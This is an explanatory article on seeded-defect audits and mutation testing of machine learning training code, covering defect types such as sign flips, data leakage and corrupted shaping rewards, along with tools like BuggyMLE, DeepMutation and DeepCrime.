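# Seeded-defect audits of machine learning training code

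## What a seeded-defect audit is

A seeded-defect audit measures how well a person or software tool finds bugs in code. The auditor plants bugs in the code, records where each one is and what it does, and gives the code to reviewers who have not seen that record. The auditor then counts how many of the planted bugs the reviewers reported. In machine learning, the audited code is the training pipeline, which is all the code that turns data into a trained model.

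Auditors plant bugs because nobody knows how many native defects (bugs that were already there) a program has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a reviewer caught. The auditor knows how many defects were seeded and records them in an answer key. The detection rate is the share of those defects that a reviewer reports.

### Origin and present interest

Gerald Weinberg proposed the method under the name "bebugging" in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, which appeared in 1971 according to *Out of Print Books by Gerald M. Weinberg*. He thought programmers were overconfident about their own work, so he suggested a system that would put random errors into a program, record where and what they were, and hide the record from the programmer. The programmer's rate of finding these seeded errors would then give an estimate of his rate of removing the unknown ones. Harlan Mills of IBM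 soon adapted fault seeding to estimate how many errors remain.

Weinberg's model was radar surveillance. An operator may watch a screen for eight hours for a rare event such as an unidentified aircraft, and tests had shown that operators needed a certain number of artificial events to stay alert. Because the system generated those events, it could also score each operator. The practice came from SAGE, the American air-defence network of the Cold War. In *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' recollections, one contributor lists mixing simulated inputs with live data among his test team's innovations.

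Weinberg conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft. This limits every audit of this kind, because a detection rate for seeded defects applies to native ones only to the extent that the two are alike. He still thought the exercise worth trying, even if a colleague had to plant the errors by hand, because the programmer would at least know that the program contained errors and that he had not put them there.

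One reason for interest in these audits today is that language models now write much of the code in AI laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure comes from Anthropic's own system for attributing lines to Claude, which the company says has gaps. It covers the whole codebase, so the share in training code could be higher or lower. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier claim of 90 per cent was probably not true.

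Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. From a retrospective analysis, the company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were known because each had caused an incident that someone noticed and traced. A mistake in training code may never cause an incident, so planting defects is one of the few ways to get a known total of bugs to measure a reviewer against.

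### The parts of a training pipeline

A small program that learns to tell ten species of bird apart might start from a data file of 10,000 photographs, each labelled with a number from 0 to 9 for its species. The data-loading code reads the file, shrinks every photograph to the same size and scales the pixel values to a common range. It then splits the collection, say into 8,000 photographs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Often it also does augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training photographs, such as mirror images, to give the model more variety.

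The model definition specifies the network, a long chain of arithmetic with perhaps a million adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs ten probabilities, one for each species. The weights start random, so at first the probabilities are meaningless.

The loss function measures how wrong each guess was as a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The training loop repeats this for each small batch of photographs, usually making many passes through all 8,000.

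After each pass, the evaluation code measures accuracy on the validation photographs, which the optimiser never uses. The programmer uses this number to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Those choices gradually adapt the model to the validation photographs too, so the programmer saves the test photographs until the end. In a competition or benchmark, somebody else holds the test labels, and the last part of the pipeline writes the model's predictions to a file for grading.

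Some models learn from reward instead. The model produces an attempt, code called the reward function scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *BuggyMLE*, a framework for planting bugs in machine learning code, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model partly in this way to repair faulty pipelines. Their reward depended on how much of the lost performance a repair recovered, whether the repaired program still ran its original components, and what fraction of the bugs the model had fixed. The reward function defines the task, as labels and loss do for the bird classifier, so a bug in it can teach the model the wrong task. The training data are the model's own attempts, so they also change as the model changes.

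### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with code they believe is sound. The code may still contain defects the auditor didn't plant, and a reviewer who reports one will seem mistaken unless someone checks. Wu and colleagues keep only projects that run fast and have a score that is stable across runs but changes when the code changes. In a project without these properties, noise would hide the effect of a planted bug.

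Then the auditor plants the defects. In the bird classifier, he might put some test photographs in the training set or attach labels to the wrong photographs. Wu and colleagues have an agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, plant the defects. The agent may put bugs anywhere from data loading to evaluation.

A planted edit counts as a defect only if it changes the result, so the auditor has to train again to check that it does. Training involves chance, and two runs of the same correct code can give different scores. Wu and colleagues therefore accept an injection only if the program crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the clean code's run-to-run variation (or by at least 10 per cent, where they have not measured that variation). If the bird classifier averages 90 per cent over repeated runs with a standard deviation of half a point,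 the seeded version must score below 88.5 per cent. Because a bundle of edits can mix harmful ones with harmless ones, Wu and colleagues also apply each edit alone to the clean code. Edits that move the score become the verified defects, and the rest stay in as decoys, which may look suspicious but don't affect the result.

The answer key records each verified defect's location in the code, the exact change and how it does harm. The reviewers get the seeded code without the key or the clean version. The auditor must also decide how much time the reviewers have and whether they may run the code, because both will affect the score.

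The auditor compares the reviewer's reports with the key. If the key lists 20 defects and the reviewer reports 14 of them, the detection rate is 70 per cent. A report that matches nothing in the key may be a false alarm or a native defect, and someone has to look at the code to tell which. Wu and colleagues ask for repairs rather than reports. They do not accept a recovered test score as proof that the bugs are fixed, so a second language model inspects the site of every bug. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models they tried, recovered the score on most tasks with ten bugs but often left individual bugs in place.

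Finally, the auditor removes the defects and checks that the original behaviour returns. Wu and colleagues verified that undoing all the edits restored the original test score exactly for their versions with one, five and ten bugs. Removal matters more in a codebase that people are using than in a benchmark, where the seeded code is only a copy, because any planted bug the auditor forgets stays in the working code as a real bug.

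### What an audit can test

An auditor can use the same planted bug to evaluate a test suite, a reader of the code or an automatic checker, and the detection rate measures something different for each.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and check that it behaves as it should. To audit the suite, the auditor runs it on the seeded code and sees whether any test fails. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes it as the standard way to measure what a suite can detect. The paper also applies the technique to the test oracle, the mechanism that determines whether an output is right. Every test run relies on the oracle without checking it, so the oracle's faults go unnoticed.

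A reader, whether a person or a language model, has to see that a line is wrong or infer it from odd behaviour. The score therefore depends on the reader's skill, the time allowed, the instructions, and whether the reader expects to find bugs. Weinberg's programmer knew there were errors to find, unlike a colleague approving a routine change.

An automatic checker applies general rules, with little or no knowledge of what the program is for. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program large volumes of inputs and report crashes and hangs. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that they can miss faults that make a program behave wrongly without crashing or hanging. A checker with fixed rules tends to miss the same kind of bug every time, so its detection rate depends heavily on which kinds the auditor plants.

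Seeded defects can also make a test suite look better than it is. Programmers often record what a program does today and write tests that fail when the behaviour changes. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* notes that such tests detect later drift but cannot reveal faults already present at the time of recording. If the programmer records the outputs before the defects are seeded, the tests will catch any seeded defect that alters a recorded output but miss every native defect that was already there. The detection rate could then be close to 100 per cent and provide almost no information about the native defects.

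### Why training code is a special case

A function that decides whether a year is a leap year is easy to test because everybody knows the right answers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) gives machine learning components as an example. Nobody can say beforehand which million weights a correct run of the bird classifier should produce, or whether it should reach 90 or 93 per cent accuracy.

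Training code that contains a mistake also tends to work. Andrej Karpathy writes of a misconfigured network in his practitioner's guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors the images but forgets to mirror their labels, and the network still performs quite well because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its own predictions. In another, a programmer means to limit the gradients, which determine the direction in which the optimiser moves each weight, but limits the loss by mistake, so training ignores the most unusual examples. The optimiser fits the weights to the program with the mistake in it, which hides part of the damage.

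The check on planted defects can exclude bugs that make a model only slightly worse. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, an edit that makes the bird classifier one percentage point worse would not count as a defect, although a native bug of that size would be well worth finding.

Ordinary tests offer limited help. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives a short proof of this for a related kind of software, probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code. If a test checks only that a program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, every program that does so passes, whether or not it describes the data correctly. The paper's remedy is to have the program simulate data and compare them with the real observations. If the real value of a statistic falls far out in the tail of the simulated values, the model is wrong in that respect.

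Training code allows similar partial checks. Karpathy recommends checking the loss before training starts. With ten species and evenly spread probabilities, it should be −ln(1/10), or about 2.3. He also recommends training on a handful of examples until the loss reaches the lowest achievable value. If it doesn't get there, the code has a bug. A program can pass both checks and still have a bug later in the pipeline.

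The validation score can mislead as well. Wu and colleagues report a planted bug that shifted the label numbering by one. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. The equivalent in the bird classifier would be a line that writes species 4 as species 5 in the file submitted for grading. The program computes validation accuracy before it reaches that line, so the programmer sees a high score and submits a file in which nearly every answer is wrong.

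An audit avoids part of this difficulty because the auditor has the clean code and its score, and can measure a seeded defect's effect without knowing the ideal result. The reviewer has no such baseline, and neither does anyone looking for native defects.

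## What counts as a defect in training code

A defect in training code is a place where the program does something other than what its author intended. The definition refers to intention rather than the model's score because some defects raise the score and many correct programs produce mediocre models. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on bugs in large-scale training, similarly defines a silent bug as one that gives no error signal but leads to a training outcome the system's developer did not expect.

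Programmers rarely write down everything they intend, so the definition leaves some hard cases. A badly chosen learning rate is one of them.

### A poor learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. The gradient is 2(w − 3), and the optimiser subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from w. Each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth per step. At η = 0.001, it shrinks by only 0.2 per cent, so training takes far longer. At η = 1.1, the factor is −1.2, so every step moves w past 3 and leaves it further away than before.

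A programmer who chooses a learning rate of 0.001 out of caution gets the slow training he asked for, so the program has no defect. One who chooses 1.1 because he doesn't know better has made a bad choice, but the program still uses the value he intended. If he meant to type 0.1 and typed 1.1, the line is a defect because it doesn't match his intention.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, describe a real case in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models on many processors at once. Training programs often change the learning rate on a schedule. The code applied the schedule after the optimiser had updated the weights, so the optimiser was still using the default rate. This is a bug even if the default rate worked well, because the optimiser did not use the rate set by the schedule.

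Other researchers count any harmful setting as a fault. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, include poor values for hyperparameters, which are settings a programmer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They argue that a network built with bug-free code may still misbehave because of how it was trained. One developer told them that changing the learning rate by one or two orders of magnitude changed accuracy by up to 10 or 15 per cent. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same categories. Hyperparameters are the largest category in its selection of real faults from the defect4ML benchmark, with 7 of 25 entries. For at least three of the faulty programs, the only fault listed is a "suboptimal learning rate".

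The broader definition, which also counts poorly chosen settings as defects, makes sense for helping a programmer whose model will not train, since the remedy is the same whether the programmer mistyped the number or misjudged it. It works badly in an audit. If the auditor changes a learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, a reviewer who sees only 0.01 cannot tell that the auditor changed it, and many competent programmers might have chosen that value. The auditor can fix this by making sure the reviewer can find evidence of the intended value, such as a comment, a configuration file or the published method that the code implements. Without such evidence, the detection rate partly measures whether the reviewer and the auditor prefer the same settings.

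The auditor also has to decide how many defects one mistake counts as. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compares faulty programs with their corrected versions and lists every type of fault that the correction involves. If a correction changes the activation function (the formula a layer applies to its output) in several layers, the paper lists that fault several times. Suppose an auditor plants the same wrong activation function in four layers, along with one unrelated bug, and a reviewer finds only the unrelated bug. The detection rate is 20 per cent if each layer counts as a separate defect, making five in total, and 50 per cent if the repeated mistake counts once, making two.

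### A flipped sign

In the one-weight model, suppose w starts at 0, where the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correct update gives w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. If the programmer gets the sign of the loss wrong, the optimiser moves the other way, to w = −0.6, and the loss rises to 12.96. After ten steps, the loss is about 0.1 in the correct program and about 345 in the faulty one.

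A plot of the loss will show that something is wrong, but not which bug caused it. With the correct sign and a learning rate of 1.1, the first step takes w to 6.6, where the loss is 12.96, the same as in the program with the wrong sign. The losses also match at every later step, because one program multiplies w − 3 by 1.2 and the other multiplies it by −1.2. Telling the two apart requires reading the code or checking the value of w.

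A flipped sign on a small part of the loss is much harder to notice. Programmers often add a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting accidents of the training data. With a penalty of 0.01w², the one-weight model settles at w = 2.97 instead of 3, or at 3.03 if the programmer subtracts the penalty by mistake. The first step from w = 0 is the same either way, because the penalty's gradient there is zero, and (w − 3)² ends up below 0.001 in both versions. If the program printed the loss with the penalty included, the programmer could spot the error, because the faulty total settles at −0.09 and a sum of squares cannot be negative. But many programs apply this penalty inside the optimiser and never include it in the printed loss.

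The harm comes from weights that the training data do not determine. At a learning rate of 0.1, the correct penalty shrinks such a weight by 0.2 per cent per step, so about a seventh of it remains after 1,000 steps. With its sign flipped, the penalty makes the weight grow at the same rate, to more than seven times its original size. The training loss may barely change while the model becomes less reliable on new data.

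OpenAI ran into a sign error of this sort in an early experiment on training language models with human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted a model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared possible continuations, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. The language model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). To keep the text natural, the researchers also applied a penalty, known as the KL penalty, that grew as the model's output drifted from what the original model would write.

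A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, that alone would normally have made the model write gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty. The two flips evidently cancelled out for the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while optimizing for the continuations that people would rate lowest. Raters had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

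A formula in the paper helps explain why the text stayed fluent. With a correct reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model assigns equal probability to two continuations, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. The trained model should produce the better one e² times as often, or about 7.4 times. Flipping only the sign of r reverses that ratio but leaves the original model's probabilities in place, so gibberish remains as unlikely as before.

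The bug raised no error, but anyone who read a few samples would have recognised it at once. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the assembly line, could have prevented it by letting any of the people rating the text stop training.

### Leaked evaluation data

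Suppose the bird classifier recognises 80 per cent of photographs it has never seen. A bug in the splitting code copies 200 of the 1,000 test photographs into the training set, and the model memorises them. On the test, it gets all 200 of those right and 640 of the other 800 (80 per cent). The program therefore reports 840 out of 1,000, or 84 per cent.

More generally, if the true accuracy is a and the model has memorised a share s of the test items, the reported accuracy is s + (1 − s)a. This exceeds a by s(1 − a), so a leak raises the scores of weak models most. If the same fifth of the test set leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent would score 60, and one at 95 per cent would score 96. Anyone comparing models on the contaminated test would therefore underestimate the differences between them.

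Programmers have little reason to look for a bug that improves their results, and an auditor can overlook one too. An auditor who keeps only edits that crash the program or lower its score, as Wu and colleagues do, would discard a data leak as harmless. To verify a planted leak, the auditor needs a separate set of photographs that the leak cannot affect.

Leakage is common in published science. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. Every review reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the running list of affected papers on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

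These totals do not show how common leakage is. The reviews' findings vary widely, from problems in 156 of 171 papers in a law review of the literature to 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging one. The 156 law papers make up nearly a quarter of the 648, and the growth since 2023 may reflect more reviewing rather than more errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but did not check the code.

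They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four arise from failing to keep training and test data apart:

- having no test set at all
- preparing the training and test data together, for example by filling in missing values from both
- using the test data to choose which variables the model gets
- leaving duplicates that end up on both sides of the split

Another type is giving the model information it should not have when making the prediction. One study predicted high blood pressure from variables that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In the other three types, the test set does not match the scientific claim. It may contain data from before the training period when the model is supposed to predict the future, tissue samples from patients who also appear in the training set, or only the easy cases. A study of autism, for instance, excluded borderline cases, which are often the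 hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined papers on predicting civil wars. Several, published in leading political science journals, had claimed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. They report that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, which is an argument for auditing code.

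In one of these studies, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. The line probably did what they wanted, but it was still a defect because they also wanted the test score to measure how well the model would predict unseen cases, and it no longer did. The definition of a defect therefore has to cover what authors intend a result to mean as well as what they intend a line to do. This makes some defects a matter of judgement, since a reviewer may need to know the field to decide whether a variable is legitimate.

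### A corrupted shaping reward

The reward for completing a task may come too rarely for a model to learn much from it. A robot in a maze, for example, might be rewarded only at the exit. Programmers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. If these are poorly designed, the model can get more reward by collecting them repeatedly than by finishing the task.

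Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) how to avoid this. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the exit. On each move from state s to state s′, the robot receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward has if it comes one step later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F never changes which behaviour is best.

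A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, so the move at step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′) − γᵗΦ(s). The first term of each move cancels the second term of the next. If the potentials are bounded, the total over an endless run is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does.

For two places in the maze, A and B, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The loop from A to B and back earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

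Now suppose the programmer clips negative values of F to zero, perhaps because they believe a bonus should never be a punishment. The move from A to B still earns 0.9, and the move back earns 0. Each further loop starts two steps later, so it counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, and looping forever earns 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7.

Suppose also that the robot can step from B to the exit for a reward of 4, and that the exit has a potential of 0. With the correct code, going from A to B and out is worth 3.6, and looping is worth nothing. With the clipped code, leaving is worth 0.9 + 3.6 = 4.5 and looping is worth 4.7, so the best strategy is to stay in the maze. Ng, Harada and Russell mention an earlier experiment that went wrong in the same way. A learning program controlling a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, and it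 ended up riding in circles near the start.

A chart of total reward would not reveal this bug, because the total rises as the robot gets better at looping, much as it would in a run without the bug. To find it, the programmer would have to count how often the robot reaches the exit, or send the robot round the loop once and check that the discounted bonuses add up to zero.

### Crashing, silent and validation-invisible defects

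A crashing defect stops the program, usually with an error message. If the bird classifier's last layer takes 512 numbers and the layer before it outputs 256, the program halts on the first batch. These defects waste time, but they are easy to notice because the run doesn't produce a finished model.

A silent defect, such as the flipped reward at OpenAI, raises no error, and training runs to the end. It may still leave plain signs in the loss curve or the model's output, and some silent defects cause crashes if they run for long enough. In the one-weight example with the flipped loss, the loss grows by 44 per cent per step and after about 240 steps exceeds the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Training then stops if the program checks for infinite values, and otherwise continues with meaningless numbers.

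A validation-invisible defect is a silent defect that also leaves the validation score intact. Wu and colleagues use "silent" only for these defects. One example is the shift they planted in the label numbering. Another is a leak from the test set into the training set, where even the test score looks healthy and only new data would reveal the problem.

Whether a defect belongs to this class can depend on the evaluation code as much as on the bug. The clipped bonus in the maze program is invisible if the validation score is the total reward including bonuses, but obvious if the score is the share of runs that reach the exit. Auditors therefore have to classify each defect for the specific pipeline in which they plant it.

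Few general checks exist for silent defects. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sort silent bugs in these libraries into nine kinds. They list a fully general check for only one kind, wrong gradients, which a program can check by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. For the others, someone has to work out the right answer for each case. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write case-specific tests from old bug reports and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, one of the most widely used deep learning libraries. About three quarters of these bugs had been there for more than three years.

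### Where real defects occur

Humbatova and colleagues set out to catalogue real faults, partly so that people who plant faults could make them realistic. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and from Stack Overflow, a site where they ask one another for help. Only 149 of the items concerned faults specific to deep learning. The researchers then interviewed 20 developers, who contributed another 226 examples. The final taxonomy has 375 examples of 92 types in five main categories:

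- the structure of the model
- the shape and format of its inputs
- training, which includes data preparation, hyperparameters, the loss and evaluation
- the use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation
- calls to the programming library

Training is the largest category. Several later tools for planting faults draw on the taxonomy.

The two kinds of evidence differed greatly. The most frequent fault online was a tensor (a grid of numbers) of the wrong shape, with 21 examples against 5 from the interviews. Interviewed developers talked more about data, giving 22 examples of missing preprocessing, such as forgetting to put the inputs on a common scale, and 12 of wrong labels, compared with 11 and 1 online. Humbatova and colleagues explain that a programmer cannot usually solve a training problem by posting a question. A wrong shape also tends to produce an error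 message that the programmer can search for, whereas a missing preprocessing step may only weaken the model. An auditor who copies defects from public bug reports will therefore probably plant too many that cause crashes.

One developer told interviewers that he had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position. The code still ran, though he didn't understand how, and he called the mistake a silent bug.

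To check the taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 other developers. They asked whether each had met a given kind of fault and, if so, how severe it was and how much effort it took to find and fix. The table gives some of the answers. The last two columns cover only those who had met the fault, so each percentage represents a handful of people.

| Kind of fault | Had met it | Called it critical | Said it took high effort |
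|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Hyperparameters | 86% | 11% | 44% |
| Preprocessing of training data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 21% | 0% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| Validation and testing | 60% | 25% | 33% |
| Optimiser | 57% | 0% | 8% |

Two thirds of the developers had met a wrong tensor shape, but none said it took high effort to fix. Problems with training data were the most widespread and took the most effort to fix. Some of these problems are not code defects. For example, the developers often complained of having too little data, which no reviewer could find by reading a program. A shortage of data is a code defect if it happens because the loading code drops half the photographs by mistake.

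The study predates today's large language models, which developers train on many GPUs at once. Each GPU holds part of the model or handles part of the data, and the GPUs must exchange results at the right moments. Yu and colleagues studied 308 bugs that developers had fixed in three libraries for this kind of training and for running the finished models. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behaviour without a crash, and failures to build or install the software. In one case without a crash, a data loader kept supplying the same prompts instead of moving on to new ones. The sample includes only bugs that people reported and fixed, so readers can learn little from it about bugs that nobody noticed.

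Developers could seldom infer a bug's cause from its symptoms, because almost any cause could produce any of the common ones. Yet 48 per cent of the repairs changed no more than ten lines, so the small edits that auditors plant are at least similar in size to many real bugs in these libraries.

Jiang and colleagues looked for silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. They reproduced 11 known bugs and found 3 new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. In eight of the 14, a GPU calculated something wrongly. In four, the GPUs exchanged results incorrectly, and in two they failed to exchange them at all. Ten bugs produced wrong gradients. Another prevented the weights from updating, and another divided the model among the GPUs incorrectly, so they trained a different model from the one the user specified.

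Two of the known bugs scaled the loss by the wrong amount. In simple gradient descent, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so a bug like this can look exactly like a poorly chosen learning rate.

The usual way to catch such bugs is to compare the loss curve with that of a simpler program that runs on one GPU. One bug picked out the wrong entries in the table that turns words into numbers. After 4,000 training steps, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes, the two curves differed by only 3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TTrace, found the same bug in 54 seconds by running a single step and comparing the two programs' intermediate results.

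Even correct programs can give slightly different results, because doing operations in a different order changes the rounding. To estimate how much difference to expect, TTrace runs the simple program twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. The bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted caused errors around 100 times larger than the rounding unit, so they stood out.

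This method assumes the simple program does what its author intended. It can reveal a mistake in how work is divided among GPUs, but if both programs read the same wrong labels or use the same flipped penalty, their results will agree and TTrace will report nothing. The simple program must also fit on one device, which rules out the largest models unless developers test a smaller version.

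## Mutation testing of neural networks

Planting defects one at a time is slow, so software engineers have automated it. In mutation testing, a tool makes many slightly faulty copies of a working program, called mutants, by applying rules called mutation operators, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign". It then runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, a tool might delete the exception for century years from a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the tests cover only 2023 and 2024, they pass on both versions and the mutant survives, which shows the programmer that the tests should include 1900.

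### Why the method needs changing

This procedure assumes that a program gives the same output every time it runs. Two runs of the same correct training program produce different models, because the weights start at random values and the examples usually arrive in random order. One run of the bird classifier might get 903 of the 1,000 test photographs right and the next 897, with the two models disagreeing on several dozen photographs. If one changed answer were enough to kill a mutant, even an exact copy of the correct program would count as killed.

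*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), one of the first attempts to adapt the method to neural networks, counts killed classes rather than killed mutants, because a large test set kills almost any mutant. A test item kills a class if it belongs to that class and the original model classifies it correctly but the mutant does not. The score is the number of killed classes, summed over all mutants, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. If one of two mutants of the ten-species bird classifier misclassifies photographs of seven species and the other misclassifies photographs of three, the score is 10 out of 20, or 0.5.

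This gives a finer scale, but it still relies on a single training run per mutant, and the result of that run may be due to chance. Later tools compare many runs.

### Changes made before training

An operator can change the data or the program before training starts, so the mutant is a model trained with the fault in place. Ma and colleagues proposed eight operators of this kind. Five change the data by duplicating, mislabelling, removing or reordering examples, or by adding noise. The other three remove a layer, add a layer or remove a layer's activation functions. Ma and colleagues kept to mild changes because arbitrary edits to training code often crash it or give obviously low accuracy within a few passes. They intended these operators for grading test data and said they were not trying to imitate human mistakes.

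In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) aimed to imitate human mistakes. They reviewed three studies of real faults and discarded the faults that always crash the program, since any test would detect those. From the rest they derived 35 mutation operators, 27 of them from a taxonomy that Humbatova and Jahangirova had helped to compile. Their tool, also called DeepCrime, implements 24 of the 35.

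| Group | Implemented operators |
|---|---|
| Training data (5) | Give examples wrong labels; delete examples; delete examples of the rarer classes; add noise; copy examples of one class under another class's label |
| Hyperparameters (4) | Change the batch size; lower the learning rate; change the number of passes through the data; stop dividing the data into batches |
| Activation functions (3) | Change one; remove one; add one |
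| Regularisation (5) | Add, change or remove a penalty on the weights; change the dropout rate; change how long training continues without improvement |
| Weights (3) | Change how the starting values are chosen; add a bias to a layer; remove a bias |
| Loss function (1) | Replace it with another |
| Optimisation (2) | Replace the optimiser; change the limit on the gradients |
| Validation (1) | Train without validation data |

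Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step to discourage memorising. A bias is an adjustable constant that a layer adds to its result. Of the 11 operators that the tool leaves out, ten change the layers and one removes data augmentation. Changing one layer often requires changes to neighbouring layers, so a mutant of this kind may crash.

None of the 35 operators flips a sign, leaks test data into the training set or corrupts a reward. The operator closest to a sign flip replaces the loss function with another standard one, which the optimiser still minimises. The only operator that concerns evaluation removes the validation data, and none changes the code that calculates a score or writes predictions to a file. The data operators require labelled examples, so there is no reward to corrupt.

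*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), which used DeepCrime to make faulty programs, describes the usual test for a killed mutant as requiring a significant drop in accuracy, so a leak would also escape that test.

Many of DeepCrime's mutation operators change a setting, such as the learning rate, to another legitimate value. A reviewer can recognise such a change as a defect only with evidence of the intended value.

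The way DeepCrime edits code creates another difficulty. The tool parses the program into a syntax tree, finds the calls that build and train the model, and either replaces a value there or inserts a call to one of its own functions. It then converts the tree back into code. A reviewer could spot the inserted call without understanding training. Python's syntax trees also omit comments, so the converted file loses any that might reveal an intended value. An auditor can borrow ideas from the list, but would have to write the defects into the code another way.

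### Statistical killing

DeepCrime decides whether a test set kills a mutant by comparing groups of training runs, a method that Jahangirova and Tonella had proposed earlier. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Train the original program 20 times and measure each model's accuracy on the test set.
2. Apply the operator, train the mutant 20 times and measure accuracy in the same way.
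3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. It must be below 0.05.
4. Calculate the effect size, which expresses the difference in relation to the variation between runs. It must not be negligible. In their experiments, Humbatova and colleagues required a Cohen's d of at least 0.5.

The test set kills the mutant only if it meets both conditions. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much runs vary within each group.

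Suppose the original program averages 98.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the mutant averages 97.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled standard deviation is √((0.2² + 0.3²)/2), or about 0.25, so d is about 1.2. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference (the typical amount chance would shift it) is √(0.2²/20 + 0.3²/20), or about 0.08 points. The observed difference of 0.3 points is 3.7 times the standard error, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value below 0.001, so the test set kills the mutant.

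With three runs of each and the same averages and standard deviations, d is still 1.2, but the standard error rises to about 0.21. The difference is then 1.4 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.22, so the mutant survives. About eight runs of each would be enough to detect the mutant if these averages and standard deviations stayed the same.

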